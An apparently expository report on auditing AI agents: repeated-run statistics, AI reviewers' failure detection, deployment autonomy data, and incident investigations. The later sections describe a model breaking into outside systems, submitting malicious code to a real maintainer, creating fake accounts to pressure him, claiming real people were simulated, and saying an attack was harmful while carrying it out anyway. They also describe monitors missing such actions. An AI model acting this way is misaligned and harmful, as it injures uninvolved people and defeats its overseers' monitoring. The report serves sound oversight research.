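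An agent's time horizon is shorter if it must succeed on every one of several runs. In an October 2026 preprint cited by Zhao, Merlet Echavarría compared the ordinary 50% horizon of METR's agents with a stricter one, the task length at which they have a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. Averaged across models, the ordinary horizon was 2.33 times as long as the stricter one on METR's first suite and 2.39 times as long on version 1.1. At those ratios, an agent with an ordinary horizon of ten hours would have a stricter horizon of a little over four hours.

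Requiring all four runs to succeed shortens the horizon less than it would if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. If they were equally hard, each run would need an 84% chance of success (0.5^(1/4)) for all four to have an even chance of succeeding, and with β = 1 the horizon would be 5.3 times shorter. On four-hour tasks, the agent in this example succeeds about 70% of the time. Four independent runs at that rate would all succeed 24% of the time, but the agent's four runs all succeed about 50% of the time, because most of its failures occur on tasks that it would fail repeatedly.

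An agent that has done a particular job correctly a few times is more likely to keep doing it correctly than its average success rate suggests, which is partly good news for users. But a few successes are much weaker evidence that the agent won't cause damage. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the approval-board task without damage in 27 of 32 runs, so a manager who had watched it succeed four times could easily have concluded that it was safe.

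### More tasks or more repeats

Whether an auditor should add tasks or repeat them depends on what the audit is for. New tasks are better for estimating an average success rate over many kinds of work, provided they cost no more than repeats, because two runs of the same task give partly overlapping information. New tasks are also better for finding damage when the auditor doesn't know which tasks are dangerous.

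Suppose an agent resembles Claude Opus 4.6 in AgentRelBench, where one task in 20 led to damage and did so in 15.6% of runs. If an auditor can afford 100 runs and draws tasks at random from a large pool, three designs compare as follows. The second column uses the design effect with ClawsBench's correlation of 0.48:

| Design | Independent runs that would be as informative about the success rate | Chance of seeing damage |
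|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 54% |
| 20 tasks, five runs each | 34 | 44% |
| Five tasks, 20 runs each | 10 | 22% |

Repeats become worthwhile when new tasks are expensive. A benchmark developer has to write each task, build its environment and check the scorer, while another run costs only computing time. If a new task costs as much as C runs, the most precise estimate of the average for a given budget comes from this number of runs per task:

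r = √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.48 and tasks that cost 25 times as much as a run, r is about five. Li and colleagues chose five runs per task as a compromise between cost and reliability, though they warn that results for individual tasks are still noisy. In an audit of ordinary use, a new task usually costs less than a repeated run, because users supply new tasks for free and repeating an old one requires restoring the systems to their state before the agent changed them.

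Repeating a task is also the only way to measure how often an agent fails at that particular task. If an agent will process the payroll every month, testing it on 100 other jobs won't show how often it gets the payroll wrong. An auditor checking whether a repair worked has to repeat the task that failed. After a fix to the approval-board problem, 18 clean runs would be fairly good evidence of improvement, since the chance of that result at the old damage rate is less than 5%.

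Repeated runs can also show whether retrying a task is likely to help. In its best ClawsBench setup, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 22 of the 44 tasks at least 60% of the time, passed six less often, and never passed the other 16. A company could reasonably let the agent retry the six if a failed attempt does no harm. For the 16, the company probably needs a better agent or better instructions. But five runs can't reliably separate these groups, because an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail all five about a third of the time.

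A sensible audit can combine the two approaches by running many tasks once, then repeating those in which the agent caused damage or nearly did. The auditor should estimate the overall rate from the first runs alone.

### Short runs under fixed conditions

AgentRelBench has only 20 tasks and ClawsBench 44, many of them designed to provoke harmful actions, so damage may not repeat in the same way in ordinary work. Khurdi chose tasks likely to produce damage on some runs but not others, because tasks on which agents always or never do damage would be of little use for studying chance. This choice made intermittent damage more likely to appear but did not guarantee it.

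Khurdi also used one sampling temperature, 0.6, throughout. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token, and a lower setting would probably make runs more alike. Every repeat had the same instructions and starting database, whereas real users phrase requests differently and leave their systems in different states. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reworded the instructions in each of its five runs per task and introduced faults in the tools, according to the team's summary, *New Paper*. Such variation gives a more realistic picture of an agent's reliability, but makes it harder to tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the agent.

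The biggest gap is in length. ClawsBench runs averaged between about 40 seconds and four and a half minutes, depending on the setup, and the time limit was never more than 15 minutes. A day-long run may give an agent many chances to do damage. If it included 20 independent decisions, each as risky for Claude Opus 4.6 as the approval-board task, 97% of runs would contain damage (1 − 0.844^20). One run would then usually show that the agent does damage, but the damage might come from a different decision in the next run, so an auditor would need many repeats to learn which decisions were dangerous.

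## How well reviewers find failures in long traces

The recognition rates used so far, such as 70%, were assumptions. Several teams have measured real ones by giving AI models recorded runs and comparing their verdicts with labels. The results depend a lot on the task, which may be to judge whether a finished run failed, to name the step where it went wrong, or to warn of a failure while the agent is still working. A model that usually notices a failed run can still be poor at finding the mistake in it.

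*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two collections from 2025 that much of this work builds on. (This is not the Zhao and Li who wrote *Failure as a Process*.) TRAIL has 148 traces from general-assistant and coding tasks, in which people marked 841 errors. Who&When has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each.

### Saying whether a run failed

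Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. They turned 1,423 of these into a benchmark. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Six AI models then read every trace and judged whether and where the run had gone wrong.

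The paper reports recall, which is the recognition rate, and precision, the share of flagged runs that really had gone wrong. Together with the numbers of good and bad runs, these also give the share of good runs that each model wrongly flagged. In this table the recognition rate comes first and the false-alarm rate second:

| AI reviewer | Software repair | Terminal tasks | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
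| GPT-5.5 | 82% / 55% | 98% / 80% | 79% / 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% / 48% | 97% / 70% | 82% / 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% / 17% | 92% / 51% | 58% / 0% |

GPT-5.5 flagged nearly every failed terminal run, but also four in five of the successful ones. If 1% of software runs had failed, more than 98% of its flags on software runs would be false. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed two thirds of the software failures. At that rate, an audit would need about three times as many runs to find the same number of failures as it would with a reviewer that missed none.

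Rahman and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of detecting a failure doesn't depend on the length of the run, because the models scored up to 88% on terminal runs and at most 70% on software runs of similar length. Their score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

F1 rises with the share of runs that failed, which was three quarters for the terminal tasks and about half for the software tasks. A reviewer who flagged every run without reading any would score 86% on the terminal tasks and 68% on the software tasks. The best models beat these scores by only about two points each. On the data-analysis runs, which average nine steps, flagging everything would score 54%, but GPT-5.5 scored 80%.

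All six models separated good runs from bad ones better on these short runs than on either kind of longer run. This is some evidence that length affects detection, although the kind of work also differed.

These rates are for task failure. Rahman and colleagues had no human labels for damage and relied on two AI reviewers, which flagged 65 unsafe actions. In one run scored as solved, the agent had deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space. But one reviewer counted three solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action and the other counted 14, so neither count is a safe estimate of how often damage occurred. A simple text search isn't a good substitute for the AI reviewers, since it missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

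Zhao and colleagues tested a cheaper kind of reviewer in CatchBench. Their programs give each run a suspicion score based on features such as the number of steps and how the steps depend on each other, without reading the text of the trace. The test covered 376 coding runs from SWE-Gym, half of which failed, and 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench, 363 of which failed. The runs came with pass-or-fail labels.

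The usual measure for such scores is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Lowering the score needed to flag a run catches more failures but also flags more successful runs, and the curve plots one rate against the other. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike F1, ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of runs that failed.

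The highest ROC-AUC was 0.85 on the coding runs and 0.67 on the customer-service runs. The 0.85 was partly luck, because the same method averaged 0.77 over 20 random starting points. A more stable method scored about 0.82. The share of failures caught also depends on how many false alarms the auditor accepts. If the auditor accepted false alarms on 5% of successful runs, a ROC-AUC of 0.82 would mean catching about 36% of failures and 0.67 about 15%, assuming the scores of failed and successful runs follow normal distributions with the same spread.

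In the coding runs, most of the signal for detecting failures came from run length. Failed runs tended to be shorter, and a flexible curve that used only run size scored 0.824. Adding information about how steps depended on each other changed the score by −0.005 (95% interval −0.026 to +0.015). On the customer-service runs, size alone scored only 0.629.

In the customer-service runs that Chen, Hafeez and Paracha compared, long conversations failed more often, so an auditor can't assume that short runs are more likely to fail elsewhere. The SWE-Gym data also contain only one run per task, so a program that had only learned to identify hard tasks could score as well as one that recognised failed attempts.

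### Warning before the end

Zhao and colleagues also scored the programs on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each trace. These are the ROC-AUC values:

| Runs and features | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, all features | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| Coding, run size only | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| Customer service, all features | 0.635 | 0.628 | 0.643 | 0.665 |
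| Customer service, run size only | 0.621 | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.629 |

Zhao and colleagues caution that a good score on the first 25% of a coding run does not make a method a usable alarm, even though scores at that point are nearly as high as on the whole run. The percentages refer to the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. The first quarter of a 40-step run has ten steps and the first quarter of an 80-step run has 20, so the size of the extract reveals how long the run will be. A fairer test would cut off every run after the same number of steps or minutes. On the customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70, the level Zhao and colleagues had set for a useful warning, even with the full trace.

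An auditor can also look for problems before a run starts. CatchBench includes 1,187 agent configurations, each listing the tools available to an agent, and the task is to identify the tools the agent doesn't need. An AI reviewer scored an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for flagging every tool. Two other AI models supplied some of the labels, and Zhao and colleagues found a flaw in their data. In one of the six sources, the necessary tool always came first, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest got a perfect score. Removing unnecessary tools can limit the damage an agent does, but this test doesn't measure whether a run will fail.

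A study by Wang and colleagues gives better reason to think that earlier warnings are possible. They analysed 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly from Who&When. In the Who&When runs, the original error came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

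An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the coordinating agent noticed a loop and changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop. A warning therefore needs to identify what is wrong.

Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence would have reached 74% of the failures, but they did not measure how often reviewers recognize failures. Claude did all the annotation, it had the information that the runs had failed, and no one measured its agreement with human annotators. Evidence that contradicts an error is much easier to spot when the reviewer already knows the run failed. A reviewer watching live would also see many harmless inconsistencies in runs that go on to succeed, but the study included no successful runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

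### Naming the step that went wrong

In CatchBench, eleven AI models read 126 of the Who&When failures and tried to identify the decisive step in each. The best, GPT-5.5, agreed with the human label in 45% of cases (95% interval 37% to 54%). Seven other models scored between 33% and 42%. Random guessing scored 12%, and the best method without a language model scored 21%. In separate runs, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did little better than GPT-5.5, scoring between 45% and 50%.

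How GPT-5.5 read the trace also made little difference. It scored 45% when it had all the steps at once, 40% when it received them one at a time, and 42% when it repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. A model may give a different answer when asked again. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 had the same overall score but named different steps in nine of the 126 cases.

On the longer runs that Rahman and colleagues tested, the best models identified the exact step in only 27% of software failures and 32% of terminal failures. They came within three steps about half the time. Failures are easier to notice than to locate partly because mistakes cluster. In the software runs, the next step was wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step, but 3% of the time after a correct one. A reviewer who misses the first mistake therefore gets several more chances to notice that something is wrong, but may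 then blame a later step.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer traces. Its 1,140 failed runs have a median of 145 steps and come from software repair, terminal work, travel planning, customer services and web browsing. The reviewer must find the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. Five existing methods, tested with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found it in 3% to 13% of runs.

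The team's method, RCTA, found it in 24%. RCTA summarises the trace in segments and uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps. It then rereads the original text of those steps and checks whether each error was already in an earlier instruction from another agent. This catches cases where an agent faithfully followed a bad instruction. Stronger models helped only slightly. On a subset of 200 runs, RCTA scored 27% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 31.5% with Kimi K3, the best of the five models tested.

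An experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates whether the model sees the right step from whether it identifies that step. They replaced RCTA's chosen excerpts with the same number of evenly spaced ones. The share of runs in which the excerpts included the right step fell by 25.5 percentage points, but accuracy fell by only six points. The model therefore often saw the right step and still chose another. Better excerpt selection alone would still leave most of these failures attributed to the wrong step.

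People find this hard too. Twenty-two computer science graduate students labelled the LongRCA traces, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. At that pace, reading 299 runs would take about 175 hours. When two students labelled the same trace, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of comparisons their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts resolved the disagreements. RCTA's 24% looks less bad given how often people disagree, but it is still well below the students' 40%.

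The labellers for Rahman and colleagues agreed much more often. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the location of the first mistake. Their runs were shorter, which probably explains part of the difference. But the labelling screen also showed suggestions from an AI model, at least for the data-analysis runs. Although labellers were instructed to check every step themselves, two people who see the same suggestion are still more likely to give the same answer, right or wrong.

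Human annotators also blamed some agents for failures outside their control. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs and found that a model provider's content filter had cut off 26 of the 58 runs in one group. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator, although the filter had stopped the coordinator. A reviewer who correctly identified the crash would be marked wrong on those runs. CatchBench uses only the other 126 runs, where the search found no such crashes.

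Zhang and colleagues chose a subset of 200 LongRCA runs to give each reviewing method nearly the same score as the full benchmark. They drew 10,000 random subsets at each of 11 sizes. A size passed if the median error was within two percentage points and the 95th percentile within six for every combination of six methods and three measures. A size of 175 narrowly failed, and 200 was the smallest that passed. Every run in the benchmark had already failed, so the result does not show how many runs an auditor must read to find a failure.

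### Whether longer traces are harder to review

Most of the traces in these tests are short by the standards of current agents:

| Test | Runs | Steps per run | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, naming the step | 126 | About 9 on average | People, from Who&When |
| Wang and colleagues | 95 | Median of 9 or 33 in the two main groups | Claude |
| Rahman and colleagues | 1,423 | 31 on average | Two people, with a third for disagreements |
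| Zhang and colleagues | 1,140 | Median of 145 | Students, with experts for disagreements |

Only LongRCA has enough long traces to compare accuracy across a wide range of lengths. These are the percentages of runs in which three of its methods named the right step:

| Method | 10–63 steps | 64–129 | 130–172 | 173–220 | 221–728 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace in one prompt | 21.4% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
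| ECHO (summaries and a vote) | 27.9% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| RCTA | 34.8% | 18.5% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 23.6% |

A model that read the whole trace in one prompt almost never found the right step in traces longer than about 170 steps. RCTA also did best on the shortest runs, but its accuracy did not keep falling as the runs got longer. How a reviewer handles the trace therefore seems to matter more on long runs than on the nine-step runs in CatchBench.

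However, the groups contain different kinds of work. The web-browsing and customer-service runs average under 60 steps, while the software repairs average 287. RCTA did best on software repair, which may have raised its score in the longest group. Zhang and colleagues avoid attributing the differences to length.

Comparing runs of the same kind removes part of this problem. Among the travel-planning runs, reading the whole trace in one prompt found the right step in 10.1% of the third with the least text and 1.3% of the third with the most, while RCTA fell only from 21.5% to 17.5%. On the customer-service runs, RCTA fell from 41.7% to 11.1%, though each of those groups had only 36 runs. Accuracy did not decline consistently with length on the web-browsing runs, or with the number of steps after the original error. These comparisons still don't hold difficulty constant, since a complicated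 trip may produce both a longer trace and a subtler mistake.

Rahman and colleagues state that their models also made larger errors on the longest runs within each kind of work, but the paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. Some of the decline in exact matches occurs because longer runs have more steps to choose from. A random guess has a one in nine chance of being right in a nine-step run and a one in 145 chance in a 145-step run.

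These tests can't show whether recognition falls with length when task difficulty stays the same. Finding the exact step that went wrong does get harder on longer traces, and the travel-planning results make it likely that the amount of text is partly responsible, at least for a model that reads everything at once. There is much weaker evidence that length affects the simpler job of judging whether a run failed. That evidence comes mostly from comparing nine-step data analysis with 30-step coding, which are different kinds of work.

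One experiment holds the task fixed but doesn't vary the length. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labels and had it choose among several attempts at the same task. Its choices raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 90.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 84.3%. Scout only compared attempts at the same task, so identifying hard tasks would not have helped, and its choices must have depended on differences between the attempts themselves. Training on labelled failures seems to have made it better at detecting these differences than a much larger general-purpose model.

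To isolate the effect of length, researchers could place the same failure in a short trace and in a long one padded with ordinary steps that don't affect the outcome. They would also need matching clean traces of both lengths, because otherwise a reviewer that flags every long trace would appear to recognize failures very well. CatchBench's τ-bench data would allow a rougher version of this test without new runs, because four models attempted each of the 165 tasks. Researchers could compare how well a reviewer separates failed from successful attempts at the same task when the attempts are short and when they are long.

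An auditor can also give the reviewer less to read. When an AI reviewed only selected actions instead of whole runs, it used 69% fewer tokens and detected 72.8% of unsafe runs, down from 81.5%. With a fixed token budget, it would therefore catch nearly three times as many unsafe runs if there were enough runs to review.

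## What deployed agents and incident investigations show

Benchmark runs use tasks that researchers chose. Records of ordinary use are closer to what an auditor would sample, but outsiders see only what companies publish. Anthropic has published figures on how long its agents work alone and on how it searched its own records for serious failures. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied a single failure in more depth, replaying it hundreds of times to see what makes it recur.

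### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

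These figures include all interactive sessions, so they probably leave out agents that run on a schedule or inside another program. They are also from early 2026, so the longest turns may well be longer now.

An auditor who picked turns at random would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one from the longest 0.1%. Picking random minutes of working time would catch long turns more often, because a 45-minute turn is 60 times as likely to come up as a median one. A series of short turns can also amount to a long run that nobody checked, because a user can start a new turn by typing "continue" without reading anything.

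Anthropic concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than users give them. It contrasts the 99.9th percentile with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though it warns that the two are not directly comparable. The comparison only weakly supports the conclusion, because users have good reason to step in early when an agent fails half of its five-hour tasks.

Claude Code users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and intervening. That's plausible, but we can't tell from the interruption rate how often users recognize problems, because nobody knows how many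 turns contained something worth interrupting. In a separate sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% were to supply missing context or corrections, and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

To study other companies' agents, Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. About 73% seemed to have some human involvement. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none but almost never missed real involvement, so at least a quarter of the calls probably had nobody involved. Involvement was lower on complex work (67%), which is harder to check afterwards, than on the simplest work (87%).

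Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but the share of runs with at least one irreversible call could be much higher. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs with 100 calls would contain at least one (1 − 0.992^100). Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the true share lower than 55%, but Anthropic can't calculate it because it has no reliable way to link separate calls into runs. The sample also gives long runs more weight, since a sampled call is 100 times as likely to come from a given run with 500 calls as from one with five.

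None of these figures measures how often the agents failed.

### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic has also searched its records for a particular kind of damage. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company looked for more:

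| Search | Transcripts | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| First search, for cyber tests that might have had internet access | About 141,000 | 3 |
| Later check of a set that the first search had missed | Not stated | 1 more |
| Wide search, first stage: signs of internet access | About 481 million | Passed 9.2 million on |
| Wide search, second stage: review by Claude | 9.2 million | The same 4, and no others as serious |

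The first search missed the fourth incident because it did not cover the transcripts containing that incident. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

The wide search first filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection to an outside system, which left 2% of them. This is a good way to look for break-ins over the internet, because an agent can't commit one without connecting to the outside system. But an agent that wrongly deletes a table on its own machine may leave no such sign.

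Finding the four known incidents again is a fairly weak test of the search. A method that recognised only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, and these four were unusually alike because the same outside partner had built all the tests involved. Checking the 472 million transcripts that the filter set aside by random sampling would have been impractical. If they contained four more incidents, auditors would have to read about 249 million transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

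The counts don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second figure is so much lower mainly because Anthropic added transcripts in which this kind of failure was unlikely or impossible.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged Claude Mythos 5's actions in one of these incidents. The model's reasoning treated its targets as simulated, which made its actions look legitimate. Llama's false refusals could mislead a grader in the same way.

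Testing before release has a different weakness, because it can end before a failure appears. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, more widely inside the company. The most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. More computers would have allowed more runs in those 24 hours, but no run longer than a day could have finished. The institute wants developers to rely more on staged release and live monitoring, which would cover longer runs but might catch some damage only after it happens.

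Live monitoring also misses failures when it doesn't cover an agent or when any one of its stages overlooks them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarifies that adversarial tests of the monitoring system for Mythos Preview covered only one key component. If such a component recognised 90% of the failures it received but an earlier stage passed on only 70% of them, the system would catch 63%. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August report includes a case in which nobody was monitoring agents with access to sensitive resources, so live monitoring could not have detected any of their failures.

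Other disclosures are harder to turn into failure rates. According to thezvi, OpenAI had such serious problems with one internal model that it took the model offline to build new safeguards. An auditor can't determine from this how many runs failed or how many failures OpenAI missed.

### An incident with a denominator

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing agents' hacking skills on simulated corporate networks when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents acted against real people and organisations. Staff then reviewed every run with automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models and two networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts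 for similar behaviour.

Staff reviewed all 122 runs in this incident, so the share with unsanctioned actions can be calculated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports ten such runs, nine of them among Mythos 5's 43. That is 21% of Mythos 5's runs, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. But the runs took place on only two networks, so they are weak evidence about what Mythos 5 would do on a third. UK AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

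In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm. The agent still did damage, because it had no authority to take these actions.

### Replaying the worst run

To find out why it happened, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They summarized the trace up to that point, as the harness does when a trace grows too long for the model. They edited the summary and let a model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the results of the model's commands, so the replays could not harm anyone.

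The edits made it progressively clearer that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, for a total of 225 per model and 2,250 across ten models. In 42% of these, the model continued the attack, which includes preparing for it. That average conceals large differences between models:

| Model and summary | Replays | Continued the attack | 95% confidence |
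|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, all 16 clarifications | 25 | 25 | At least 89% |
| Mythos 5, the same plus an instruction not to attack | 25 | 3 | 3% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, all nine levels | 225 | 0 | At most 1.3% |

Replays are good for showing what changes a failure rate. The first two rows differ only by one added section of the summary, so the instruction almost certainly caused the drop. Sixteen pieces of evidence that the target was real had no visible effect on Mythos 5, while a direct prohibition prevented most but not all of the attacks. An auditor studying 25 unrelated runs could not have separated the effects of the evidence and the prohibition as clearly.

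The researchers also paused the models and asked them about the situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. An audit of its single responses would have passed it in a situation where every long run failed.

Five other models also frequently attacked when they said that this would harm a real person. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5. Questioning an agent can therefore show what it is able to recognise, but it is a poor substitute for observing what the agent does.

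Reviewers would miss many attacks if they relied on signs of doubt in an agent's reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking replays included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A filter that searched for such reasoning would miss at least 43% of each model's attacks, and far more for some models.

Reading only the end of a run would not help a reviewer much. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, it became more likely to claim that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it had seen justified the change. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged that the new results pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays, toward a link in only one and neither way in six. The last few steps would show a confident claim but little sign of how weak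 its basis was.

Some of the confusion came from the summary, which originally called real people "personas". A reviewer who starts reading after such a summary may accept the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this language in all their replays, so even the replays without clarifications are not exact repeats of the original run.

Opus 5 also classified the outcome of every replay, and the main report gives no estimate of how often it was wrong.

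### Why a replay rate is not a deployment rate

A replay measures what happens once an agent has reached a particular situation. If each run reaches at most one risky situation, the overall failure rate is:

F = Σ wr

Here w is the share of runs that reach a situation, r is the chance of failure from that point, and the sum covers all such situations. The replays estimate r for one situation, but even another 10,000 of them would provide no information about w. If r is 100%, the situation adds one percentage point to the failure rate if it arises in one run in 100, but only a thousandth of a point if it arises in one run in 100,000.

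This situation was also extreme, because Mythos 5 had already begun its attack when the replays started. It continued the attack in all 25 replays with every clarification in place, but only nine of its 43 original runs had included any unsanctioned action.

A second experiment gives some idea of how much the situation matters. The researchers generated 100 different simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

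| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
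| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in replays of the incident but never delivered one in this test. The two tests use different definitions, and only the first counts preparing an attack, but the contrast still shows that a rate measured in one situation can be a very poor predictor of the rate in others. GPT-5.5's clean record also deserves less trust than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it ran into obstacles and might not stop in a setting with fewer of them.

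GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs were five attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If all five attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, the upper limit on its failure rate for scenarios like these would be 3% instead of 0.6%. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because in 153 of its 200 runs it used up its context window before reaching the planned end, so it had less time to fail.

These scenarios are more varied than the replays, but the researchers designed them to test for this kind of attack. Mythos 5's 60% is therefore not a deployment rate, and neither is its 100% in the replays.

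XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models did much better, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models did so much more often. More replays of the same kind can't settle this if the models recognise them as tests too.

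Agents can also make the opposite mistake and take real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend counting bad behavior as evidence of a problem even when a model writes that nothing is real. That seems right for audits too, because Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was not real.

Which incidents become public also depends on what people happen to notice. UK AISI's investigation began with unusual network traffic, and an agent that put a wrong figure in a spreadsheet would not have caused any. If one company notices 60% of its incidents and another notices 10%, the first will have six times as many to disclose, even if their agents are equally safe.
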